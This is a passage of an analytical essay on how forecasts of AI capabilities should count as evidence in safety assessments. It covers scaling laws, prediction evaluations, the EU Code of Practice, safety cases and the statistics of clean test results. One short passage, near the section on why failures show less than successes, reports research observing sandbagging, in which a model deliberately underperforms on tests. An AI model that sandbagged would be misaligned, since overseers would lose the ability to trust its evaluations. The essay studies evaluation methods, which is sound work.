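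This success is limited evidence. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because the smaller models solved them too rarely to estimate a pass rate. If a small model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, a thousand attempts will probably produce no successes. The dangerous abilities that assessors most want to forecast may well be this rare in small models. OpenAI also reported a trend that would have misled a forecaster. On Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging whether a past bet was sensible, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the pattern. The report gives neither GPT-4's training compute nor the place where OpenAI registered its predictions, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI about the compute ratios and the timing of the predictions.

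Still, this counts as a forecast in the sense the defenders need. OpenAI made a prediction about a particular model, using a method it had fixed beforehand, and could have been embarrassed if the prediction had been wrong. It wrote that it planned to register predictions "across various capabilities" before future large training runs and hoped others would do the same.

### Predicting skills from scale since GPT-4

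Researchers have since tried to extend this success from loss to practical skills, with mixed results. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) convincingly explain part of the difficulty in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*. They studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The probability a model assigns to the correct answer usually rises smoothly with scale, but the score depends on whether that probability is higher than those of the wrong answers, which also change.

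A small model might give the correct answer a probability of 20% and the strongest wrong answer 10%, so it gets the question right. A larger model might give the same two answers 40% and 45%, so it gets the question wrong even though it is better at predicting the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect by correlating results on each question with computing power. On one science benchmark, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log probability of the correct answer. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the correct answer with the other options, and scoring each question as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

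*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped suddenly, varied noisily or showed no trend. The details of the test also mattered. On one set of common-sense questions, one research group's models improved and declined irregularly, while another group's followed a clean curve. The paper relies on existing experiments and limits its conclusion to current practice, so 39% is not necessarily a fixed property of AI.

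Other work is more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows the training budget predictably if researchers fit it directly, without first predicting an intermediate quantity. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends OpenAI's HumanEval formula with a term for failures that would remain at any scale. It also varies the number of attempts a model gets at each problem as a way to make results easier to predict.

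A curve that fits past data well can still forecast poorly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment in which an S-shaped curve closely matched a model's accuracy over the first 80,000 training steps. At 1.4 million steps, which took about 18 times as much computing power, the curve overestimated accuracy by around 11 percentage points. An error of that size could easily put the forecast for M2 on the wrong side of the 85% danger level in the running example.

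Some failed forecasts may be the experimenter's fault. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on a model with 268 million. They varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations they found no usable trend, with 64 the trend was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. A developer who had tried only 16 might have concluded that the larger model was unpredictable. The researchers warn that extrapolation compounds small errors even with careful tuning.

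Pre-training is also only part of what makes a model capable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that later training can change performance substantially, so models pre-trained with similar amounts of computing power can differ widely. It therefore estimates a high boundary, near the best performance that models achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute, instead of the average. That is closer to what a safety assessor needs, because the assessor worries about what M2 can do under good elicitation, and an average includes models whose developers did not try very hard.

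Loss is fairly predictable, and so are some benchmarks, but many skills are not yet. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also concludes that reliably predicting performance on particular tasks remains a challenge. These limits are compatible with counting forecasts as evidence. A forecast of M2's loss deserves more weight than a forecast of its hacking ability, and how much more should depend on the forecaster's record.

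### Testing the evaluator's predictions

Alan Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, proposes testing whether developers can predict their own models. In a prediction evaluation, someone receives the results of one set of tests and has to predict the results of another set that they have not seen. Chan imagines a regulator that must approve risky models before release:

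1. The developer submits a model and its test results.
2. The regulator builds new tests of the same general kind, perhaps with more varied inputs.
3. It puts the developer in a monitored setting, where the developer cannot run the new tests, and describes them in detail.
4. The developer answers yes or no to whether the model will succeed at each one.
5. Someone runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the answers.

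If the developer's predictions are little better than chance, the developer probably does not understand how its results apply to new situations. The regulator could then demand more tests or closer monitoring, or block the release until the predictions improve.

Chan treats 50% accuracy as roughly chance on yes-or-no questions, but this baseline works only if the model passes about half the tests. If the model fails 90% of them, a developer who always predicts failure is 90% accurate without showing any understanding of the model. Chan's suggestion of comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute, would deal with this problem. Asking for probabilities and grading them with the Brier score would also help.

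Chan has his own doubts about the idea. A developer who is unsure how well its results generalise could run more tests instead of making predictions. Perhaps nobody can predict test results well, in which case it would be pointless to keep checking individual developers. Underestimating a model's capabilities is also usually more dangerous than overestimating them, but if the regulator punishes underestimates more heavily, developers will learn to overestimate everything. Chan suggests that regulators could also grade the reasoning behind the predictions, or penalise a consistent tendency to overestimate.

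These are predictions about new tests of an existing model, so they are not capability forecasts in the full sense. But a regulator can score 200 of them in an afternoon, while forecasts about the next model may take a year to resolve. The same procedure could be used across model generations, with M1's results as the first set and M2's as the second, though a developer who predicts M1 well might still miss what M2 gains from a new training method.

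### Guarantees and probability ranges

A critic asked Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* Hobbhahn replied that evaluations could support a forecast in the form of a probability distribution over what a model will be able to do, together with a threshold that everyone agrees on beforehand. He thinks a strict guarantee is unattainable, because it would require something close to a mathematical proof that the model will not behave in some way, even with elicitation techniques that nobody has invented yet.

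In his example, developers treat a model differently if the 95% upper bound of the forecast crosses an agreed danger level, here 85% of the tasks. Suppose the developer's best guess is that M2 will solve 78% of the tasks, with a 5% chance that it solves more than 88%. The developer has to add protections because the upper bound is above the danger level, even though the best guess is below it. If a more precise method lowered the upper bound to 83%, the developer could go ahead under the ordinary rules. This gives developers a reason to improve their forecasts, but it also tempts them to claim more precision than they have, which only a record of past forecast ranges would expose.

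Hobbhahn expects researchers to develop scaling laws for AI agents and to learn roughly how quickly elicitation improves. A team that had spent a million dollars and ten person-years getting the best out of a model could then estimate what ten or a thousand times as much effort would achieve. It could widen the range of its estimate according to how wrong its earlier ones had been. He sees such estimates as one of several layers of protection.

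The proposal depends on a meaningful capability threshold. In a November post, Apollo Research (2024) had itself complained that the field of defining clear thresholds and designing tests for them was still young, and that it was hard to be sure of having elicited a model's full ability. A well-calibrated forecast of M2's score is of limited use if nobody knows whether 85% is the dangerous level.

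### Evidence in the inexact sciences

The idea that forecasts can be evidence without a proof behind them is much older than the debate about AI. In *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, Helmer and Rescher (1959) argued that a prediction need not have the same logical structure as an explanation. In an exact science like astronomy, the laws that explain a past eclipse also allow someone to deduce the next one. They argued that this symmetry does not hold in the inexact sciences, which in the RAND Corporation's 1960 edition include engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences. A doctor may predict reasonably well that a patient will recover without being able to deduce it from any law.

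Helmer and Rescher concluded that such fields could make systematic use of expert judgement and simulation. They thought experts should earn trust through their record rather than their title, including whether about 70% of the things they called 70% likely came true. Aligica and Herritt (2009), in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, describe the role of local, tacit and personal knowledge as one of Helmer's central claims. Aligica (2003) calls predictive arguments evidential instead of demonstrative, meaning that they can support a conclusion without proving it.

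Helmer and Rescher's argument is a good answer to the objection that a forecast needs a law behind it. It offers less support for forecasts by AI experts with no track record, because it gives weight to judgement that has been checked. The results of forecasting tournaments are relevant to how often judgement about AI has been checked.

Climate science offers a more demanding comparison, because researchers made numerical projections decades ago that can now be checked against observations. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970, with observations up to 2017. The study used projections made in advance because hindcasts, the field's name for backtests, are not always independent of the adjustments that modellers make to match the past.

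Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed rate of warming, four projected too much and three too little. But a climate projection depends on a guess about future emissions as well as on physics, and modellers cannot foresee economic growth or government policy. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared how much warming each model gave per unit of "forcing", the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the planet. Suppose a model projected 1 degree of warming from 2 units of forcing, and the world got 0.75 degrees from 1.5 units. The temperature projection was too high, but both ratios are half a degree per unit, so the physics was right. On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, a figure in the sixth assessment by the United Nations climate panel (IPCC), uses this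 comparison.

The same correction would suit AI. Suppose the developer forecasts 90% for M2 assuming four times the computing power, but uses eight times and gets 95%. An assessor should judge the method by what it predicts for eight times the computing power. The correction could easily excuse every miss, so it needs independent figures for the actual inputs. Climate researchers had such figures, and three projections still failed after the correction. But AI developers often keep their training compute secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

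The study also contains an example of the cancelling errors that Oreskes and her co-authors warned about. Several models from the 1970s did not account for the time the oceans take to warm, which made their response to forcing too strong. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. The errors roughly cancelled, so the temperature projections were fairly accurate.

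### Where the comparison with AI fails

Climate models rest on settled physical theory. Physicists understand why carbon dioxide traps heat and can measure the effect in a laboratory, so they have grounds for expecting the relationship to hold at concentrations nobody has yet observed. Scaling laws are mostly curves that have fitted the data so far. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a model acquires a particular skill at a particular size, or of what would make the curve change shape. A scaling law's record of accurate forecasts is therefore weaker evidence once developers change how they train models.

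Temperature is also easier to predict than AI capabilities. A degree meant the same thing in 1970 and 2017, but researchers replace AI benchmarks as models approach the maximum score. The time-horizon trend avoids part of this problem by using human working time, but there are doubts about whether it can support extrapolation.

The record in AI is short as well. Suppose a developer has given a 95% upper bound for each of five generations of models, and every model stayed below its bound. If each bound really had a 95% chance of holding, all five would hold about 77% of the time. If the chance were only 80%, making each bound four times as likely to fail, all five would still hold about 33% of the time. Five successes are therefore mild evidence for the developer's method, but far too few to show that the chance of a dangerous surprise is 5% rather than 20%.

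A good record on one kind of forecast may not transfer to another. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, agrees that people should judge forecasting methods by their track records. He thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI systems can already do to some extent, but a poor one for tasks they cannot do at all. His example is a table of AI's abilities that the researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016, which mentioned neither programming nor mathematics. Someone who carefully extrapolated every ability in the table could have earned an excellent Brier score without ever predicting whether a model would be able to write code.

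## The case for admitting forecasts as a separate kind of evidence

People who take the middle position want risk assessments to include forecasts, but under a separate heading, with separate standards, and never presented as test results. A company's annual report is organized similarly. Auditors check the past year's accounts, and in a separate section the directors describe what they expect next year, usually with warnings. Investors use both and can tell expected sales from actual ones.

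The main argument for treating forecasts as a separate kind of evidence is that they go wrong in different ways from test results. M1's score of 60% may understate its ability because the testers elicited it badly, and another team could discover this by trying harder. The forecast that M2 will solve 90% may be wrong because the trend behind it doesn't continue, and further tests of M1 probably wouldn't reveal that. An assessor who knows which claims are forecasts can request more testing to check a score and leave a wider safety margin for a forecast.

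Treating forecasts as a separate kind of evidence also allows an assessment of M1 to mention that its developer expects M2 to pass the danger level. Strict exclusion would, oddly, forbid this. But if the standards for forecasts are looser than those for other evidence, a developer may prefer to present its most doubtful claims as forecasts, so the merit of this position depends on the standards it sets for them.

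### Two standards in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risks", such as helping people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. The EU's Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives these companies a voluntary way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risks. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

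The Code puts trend forecasts and model tests in separate steps. Under Measure 3.1, a company gathers "model-independent information", which may help in assessing several models and isn't about any particular one. The Code's examples include literature reviews, records of past incidents, interviews with experts, and forecasts of general trends in computing power, algorithms, data and energy. Under Measure 3.2, the company tests the model itself. The separation is fairly loose. The Code groups forecasts with incident records, which are observations. Its list also only gives examples, so a company could leave trend forecasts out.

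The Code is stricter about timeline estimates, which Measure 1.1 makes compulsory. Each company must write a framework describing how it manages systemic risks. For most of these risks, the framework defines systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the company's models have not reached. The company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on forecasts pooled with other companies. It must justify the estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

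Suppose M1's developer sets a tier at 85% of the 200 tasks. The developer would have to report M1's 60% as a test result and estimate in its framework when it will have a model above 85%. That estimate would show that the developer expects M2 to pass the tier next year.

The Code asks for quite different things from the two kinds of evidence:

| | Model evaluations | Timeline estimates |
|---|---|---|
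| Quality standard | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | Justification, assumptions and uncertainties |
| Outside involvement | Independent evaluators, with some exceptions | Pooled forecasts, if the company wishes |
| Comparison with later events | Updates if new developments undermine the results | No scoring of past estimates |

Appendix 3.1 requires model evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", and the glossary defines this phrase only for model evaluations. A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the conditions of the test, which requires, for example, enough tasks and no test questions in the training data. The measures on forecasting set no standard of accuracy. A company that estimated it would pass the next tier in "one to ten years" and explained its assumptions honestly would probably comply.

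Recital 7 of the Code applies the precautionary principle to risks that the available scientific data cannot fully assess, and concludes that companies should extrapolate from current rates of adoption and research when they identify systemic risks. This argument for using forecasts is that ignoring a trend may be dangerous, and it would apply even if most extrapolations turned out to be wrong.

Under the Code, a forecast can still delay a release even if the latest test result is fine. Measure 4.2 lets a company go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company must also act before going ahead if the risks are "reasonably foreseeable to be soon not determined to be acceptable". But the measure doesn't define "soon" or specify how likely the change must be, which leaves the company a lot of discretion.

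Measure 4.1 comes closest to requiring a track record. It requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, poor elicitation, safeguards that fail, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If a developer's last three forecasts were too low by 4, 6 and 8 percentage points, it could reasonably subtract 8 points from the danger level of 85% and act as soon as it forecasts a score of 77%. The Code has no formula for this, so another developer with the same record could subtract only 2 points.

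### How to score a timeline estimate

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers who want to follow the Code. It leaves blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the time until a developer passes its next tier. In its example tier for cyberattacks, a model can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A forecast about this tier could resolve fairly clearly if the developer also named the set of challenges.

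A developer that fills in 6, 14 and 30 months is claiming a 10% chance of passing the tier within 6 months, 50% within 14 and 90% within 30. If ten companies each made one such estimate for each of the four systemic risks that the Code names (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), there would be 40 estimates to check.

If the estimates were well calibrated, companies would pass about 4 of the 40 tiers before their 10th percentile dates and about 20 before their median dates. If companies passed 12 before their 10th percentile dates, and no single breakthrough explained most of the surprises, the companies would almost certainly be expecting dangerous capabilities too late. An assessor would know this long before most of the estimates had resolved.

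The Commission's AI Office, which oversees these companies, already receives much of what it would need to do this. Companies that sign the Code must send it their full frameworks within five business days of approving them, and date and explain every later change. The Office could therefore compare old estimates with the dates on which companies report passing their tiers. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

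It is less clear whether the Office has enough staff to judge forecasts. When the Commission published the Code, the experts who had led the chapter's drafting warned that nobody at the Office was assigned to follow frontier developments and work out what they meant for its work. They called for a foresight unit staffed by people with strong technical records.

On 27 March 2026, a taskforce of the AI Office and the companies that signed the Code discussed aggregated, anonymised forecasts. A precise estimate could reveal a company's plans to competitors, so anonymity removes one reason to be vague. But it means that outsiders can score only the combined forecast and cannot hold individual companies accountable for theirs. Aggregation is also difficult because each company defines its own tiers, so their forecasts of when they will pass the next tier are not comparable. The companies would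 have to forecast a shared target, such as METR's eight-hour hacking challenges.

At its fourth meeting, on 17 July, the taskforce discussed how information about real-world use could supplement tests done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports that the AI Office wants this information to inform several steps of the risk assessment. CADE's short summary doesn't mention forecasts, but monitoring could improve them, because under Measure 3.5, companies are to make their best efforts to collect information for their timeline estimates while a model is in use.

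### Forecasts in developers' own policies

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the Code. OpenAI has also explained how its safety work fits the Code's requirements (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). All three had safety policies before the Code existed, and those policies used forecasts in different ways.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to including informal forecasts in each full capability assessment. Its staff were to estimate how likely further training and elicitation were to improve a model's results before the next round of testing. The forecast covered a short period and appeared alongside the test results, so it could affect the decision about whether the model was safely below a dangerous level.

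The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold to flag when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next evaluation. For M1, the developer might set the alert at 70% because it expects scores to rise by no more than 15 points between tests. The threshold therefore depends on a forecast, even though only a test result can set off the alert. If scores rise by 20 points between tests, a model at 69% could pass 85% without any warning. A reader who sees only the score and the threshold might not realise that the policy relies on a forecast.

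In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would forecast how risks were likely to develop, mainly so that it could prepare safety and security measures early. This is a less demanding use than deciding that a model is safe. If the forecast is too pessimistic, OpenAI builds some protections earlier than necessary.

None of these commitments required a probability and a date, so the policies alone didn't ensure that the forecasts could be scored. Public statements can have the same weakness. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in its safety report on Deep Research, an AI research agent, that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to reach that level in the near future. METR's template notes that the developers of ChatGPT Agent, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think later treated these models,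 as a precaution, as possibly having reached their equivalents of this level. OpenAI's forecast looks good in hindsight, but it gave no date, and a precautionary decision doesn't confirm that a model had the dangerous ability. A timeline estimate can be scored only if the developer says in advance whether a precautionary decision will count as reaching the level.

### Scenarios instead of point estimates

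Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise planners to treat forecasts of human-level AI as scenarios rather than as "point estimates to optimize around". One reason is that asking AI researchers the same survey question in a different way can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, so any single date partly reflects how the question was worded.

Sarma and colleagues want planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, have serious consequences and are hard to prepare for. Planners would work out a response to each and decide in advance what observations would make them reconsider. Suggested triggers include AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks without human help, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise scenarios in which progress takes much longer.

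The evidence should match the decision. Security measures should depend on what AI systems can do and whether this changes existing risks, for instance by giving attackers an advantage over defenders. Policies for workers can respond to observed changes in jobs and productivity.

M1's developer could apply this advice to M2 by preparing for a scenario in which M2 passes 85% halfway through training. It would hire security staff in advance and pause the run if a partly trained M2 scores 75%. If the forecast behind the scenario is wrong, the developer may waste money on security, but it does not have to rely on the forecast to show that M2 is safe.

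This approach still needs some probabilities, because someone has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to spend money on. The 75% trigger also works only if M2 is unlikely to rise from 74% to 85% between tests, which again requires estimating the gap between a precursor and a danger. Sarma and colleagues themselves think that trends in computing power and the regularity of scaling laws can usefully guide near-term action. Their advice is mainly for governments planning for human-level AI, which is much harder to forecast than M2's score on 200 tasks.

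Two of their other recommendations could improve a developer's forecasts more directly. They suggest making forecasts conditional on the available choices, since a single probability rarely helps anyone decide what to do. A 60% chance that M2 passes the danger level is alarming, but the developer learns more from knowing that the chance is 60% with four times M1's computing power and 20% with twice as much. They also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. The Code generally requires outside evaluators for tests, but lets companies forecast the capabilities of their own models.

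### Forecasts inside a safety case

A safety case has to support a single claim, whereas planners can keep several scenarios in mind. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a case for the claim that releasing an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The case is an "inability" argument, meaning the system is supposed to be safe because it can't do the harm. It divides the main claim into two: that the system would not make attackers more effective at conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Each of these rests on further claims, down to ones that an assessor has to judge directly.

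Some of these claims require probabilities for future events. Barrett and colleagues estimate them with a version of the Delphi method, which Helmer helped to develop at RAND. In an ordinary Delphi study, experts give their estimates and reasons anonymously, see the others' answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replace the experts with language models. Other people can then repeat the procedure and read the reasoning behind each probability, which is harder with a panel of people.

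But a repeatable estimate can be wrong every time. Language models trained on similar texts may make the same mistake, and their agreement would then look like evidence that the answer is right. The procedure therefore provides the reproducibility that the Code requires of tests, but it doesn't show that the answers are accurate.

Barrett and colleagues would base confidence in a forecast on the track record of the process that produced it. If a weather forecaster's predictions of sun have been wrong 1 time in 20, and that record is a good guide to the future, the forecaster can be 95% confident in the next prediction of sun. Without such a record, a probability in a safety case may only be someone's judgement.

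Even good judgements may not give enough confidence once the safety case combines them. Barrett and colleagues tried two ways of combining the probabilities p₁ to p₇ of seven components in a small fragment of the case:

Product: C = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

Sum of doubts: C = 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

C is the confidence in the overall claim. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the claim needs all of them. With either method, reaching 95% overall takes about 99.3% confidence in every component. If the confidence in each is 95%, multiplying them gives only about 70% overall, and subtracting the summed doubts from 100% gives 65%.

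One uncertain forecast can therefore limit confidence in the whole case. Suppose we have 99.9% confidence in each of six components that rest on tests, but only 80% in the seventh, which is a forecast. Multiplying these gives about 79.5%, and even perfect tests would raise that only to 80%. Barrett and colleagues suspect that developers will find it very hard to reach the required confidence, especially where the components depend on uncertain future outcomes. They suspect it will be even harder for a complete safety case than for a fragment.

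They point out that a different structure might help, such as several diverse arguments for the same claim. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, both fail only 1% of the time. But if both assume that M2 will stay below 85%, one wrong forecast defeats both. A developer could also make a weaker claim, such as that the chance of causing more than a stated amount of damage is below a stated percentage. It may be easier to be highly confident in such a claim, although someone still has to justify the percentage.

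A written safety case at least keeps the forecast visible, and it gives readers much more information than a single risk score does. A reader who sees 79.5% at the top can follow the argument down to the component that causes most of the doubt.

### Whether the labels survive a combined score

The Code brings tests and forecasts together again in Measure 3.4, where a company estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate must take into account information from the earlier steps. It may be a word such as "moderate", a position in a matrix or a probability distribution. METR's template similarly compares a model with the risk tiers using both its current capabilities and its "projected trajectory".

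The two kinds of evidence have influenced each other by this point. Measure 3.2 tells companies to use model-independent information when they design their tests, so a forecast can affect which abilities they test. Appendix 3.3, the part of the Code about testing safeguards, also calls for a forecast, since it asks companies to consider how likely the safeguards are to become more or less effective in future.

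A combined score can hide a lot of information. Suppose developers A and B each estimate the chance that a model they have released will cause serious harm over the next year. Both count the harm it might do with its present abilities and the extra harm it might do if better elicitation takes it past the danger level.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm from present abilities | 3.5% | 0.5% |
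| Forecast chance of passing the danger level | 5% | 35% |
| Chance of extra harm if it does | 10% | 10% |
| Combined chance of harm, roughly | 4% | 4% |

Both developers would score 4% and could describe the risk as "unlikely", so anyone who saw only the scores would have no reason to treat them differently. But A is mainly worried about what its model can do now, so it should test further or strengthen its safeguards immediately. B's estimate depends mostly on a forecast. If the true chance of passing the danger level is twice as high as each developer thinks, A's combined risk rises to 4.5% and B's to 7.5%.

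The labels can be preserved if the assessor also receives the numbers behind the score. The AI Office should receive much of this information about tests. Under Measure 7.3, a company's report on a model must include all relevant test results, an explanation of how the company ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The company must also justify its risk estimate. The measure has no comparable list for forecasts, though it calls for any information relevant to understanding the results of the risk analysis. The public may learn much less, because Measure 10.2 only requires companies to publish summaries, and only where these are necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks.

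Martino Lena argues more broadly that safety assessments depend on decisions about what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and that companies do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling companies how to make them. Her complaint seems strongest about disclosure to the public, since companies that follow the Code must explain to the AI Office how they decided to proceed with a model, and keep track of key decisions in case the Office asks about them. The weight a company gives to a forecast could reasonably count as one of these decisions.

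Companies could improve their reports by giving each risk estimate with and without the forecast. A would then report 4% and 3.5%, while B would report 4% and 0.5%, and the AI Office could see at once which developer's forecast it needed to examine. Even B's 0.5% would depend on a judgement about the tests' external validity as well as on the test results.

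## Whether testing and forecasting can be cleanly separated

To exclude forecasts from an evaluation, or to report them under their own heading, an assessor has to know which claims are forecasts. M1's score of 60% plainly isn't one, and a prediction of M2's score next year plainly is. Most of what matters in a safety assessment lies somewhere between. The claims below go progressively further beyond what the testers saw:

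| Claim | What the assessor has to assume | When someone could show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| M1 solved this task | The scoring is right | At once, by checking the answer |
| M1 will solve similar tasks | The new tasks come from the same pool | At once, by running more of them |
| M1 cannot do X | No other elicitation method would succeed | Whenever somebody gets M1 to do X |
| M1 will be safe in use | Real use resembles the tests | After release |
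| M2 will be safe | M2 will not differ too much from M1 | Once M2 exists |

Only the claim about M2 concerns a model that nobody has trained yet, but the claims about M1 are also predictions. "M1 will solve similar tasks" is a modest one that testers can check in an hour. "M1 cannot do X" is worded as a statement about the present, but it also covers every future attempt for as long as copies of M1 exist, including attempts with tools that nobody has invented. "M1 will be safe in use" is a forecast because it is about events after the assessment.

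An evaluation could avoid forecasts by reporting only that M1 failed at X in 60 attempts with certain tools, but it would then give no reason to release M1. A test result therefore starts to become a forecast well before anyone mentions M2. The claims along the way differ most sharply in when people can check them. People can find out today whether M1 solves more tasks of the same kind, but they have to wait to learn whether it is safe in use, just as they have to wait for M2.

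### Why failures show less than successes

If a model breaks into a test network, later tests can't overturn the finding that it has at least that much ability, whereas a failure may only mean that the testers elicited its abilities badly. Barnett and Thiergart report a case in which GPT-4 Turbo's score on a security benchmark rose from 5% to 71% when the set-up changed. A developer that had set its danger level at 50% would have judged the model safe on the first result and dangerous on the second. The 5% score was accurate for the set-up used, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the model could exploit very few of the flaws in the benchmark.

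Testing the parts of a dangerous task separately doesn't remove the problem. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails at every part might still reach the required level by learning from examples or instructions in a user's prompt. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that failing to find vulnerabilities does not mean the risk is low, especially if the searchers had little access or time.

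When assessors judge the risk of misuse, they can replace "M1 cannot do X" with the weaker claim that attackers cannot get M1 to do X. Testers may have advantages over attackers. For instance, the developer can give testers a version without safety training or let them train the model further on the dangerous task. If the testers still fail, less well-equipped attackers will probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle but think current evaluations fall well short of what it requires. The argument also assumes that attackers never obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because with these they could do the same further training. So even the weaker claim includes a prediction about the developer's security.

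The weaker claim does not help if the danger is that the model will act on its own aims, because the model might use abilities that no tester found or deliberately do badly on the tests. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed this deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, in experiments.

Success also needs some interpretation. A model that has memorised the answer to a programming problem will pass without being able to solve a similar new one. The lower bound set by a pass is certain only for the task the model did. Extending it to an ability requires evidence that the model's method would work on other tasks.

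### What sixty failures show

Statisticians can say exactly how much a run of failures shows, under certain conditions. Suppose testers pick 60 tasks at random from a large pool of difficult hacking tasks, and M1 fails them all. If M1's true success rate over the pool is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

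The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 60 trials, the upper limit is about 5%. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983 to address what a small trial without side effects shows about a drug.

A limit of 5% may not be reassuring, because at that rate an attacker with 100 such tasks to choose from would expect to succeed at five. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 trials with no successes.

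The trials also have to be independent. Test-writers often produce many versions of the same problem, and a model that fails one version tends to fail the others. If the 60 tasks were really six problems in ten versions each, and M1 always solved either every version of a problem or none, the testers would have run only six separate trials, and the upper limit would be 39%. Real benchmarks usually lie between these extremes, so assessors need to know how strongly results on related tasks are correlated.

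Even with perfect independence, the limit would apply only to tasks from the same pool under the same conditions. It wouldn't cover a kind of attack the test-writers left out, or M1 with better tools.

### A formal limit on clean results

In the single-author preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to get harmful answers from a model. Kaur's main claim is that a clean result can be strong evidence about common harms but almost worthless for very rare ones.

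The argument compares two possibilities. Either the model gives harmful answers at some rate p, which would be unacceptable, or it gives them at half that rate, which would be acceptable. After n prompts without a harmful answer, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by the factor

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. If p is 1%, a clean result on a test of that size makes Λ about 0.07, and someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If p is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%.

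Kaur then proves two theorems about the largest feasible test. Together they show that above a certain harm rate, some feasible test would be informative enough if it found no harmful answers, but below that rate none would be. If "informative enough" means halving the odds and the largest feasible test uses 100,000 prompts, the boundary is about 1.4 harmful answers per 100,000.

The proofs are sound and, as Kaur acknowledges, the mathematics is elementary. Λ gets smaller as n rises and closer to 1 as p falls, so the cap on n determines the best result a test could give. But the theorems assume roughly independent trials, a fixed rule for what counts as harmful, and the cap itself. The figure of 100,000 prompts is an illustration, and a developer that could afford ten times as many would lower the boundary tenfold, so "impossible" here means too expensive. Using half the rate as the comparison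 matters less, since comparing p with zero would only halve the number of prompts needed.

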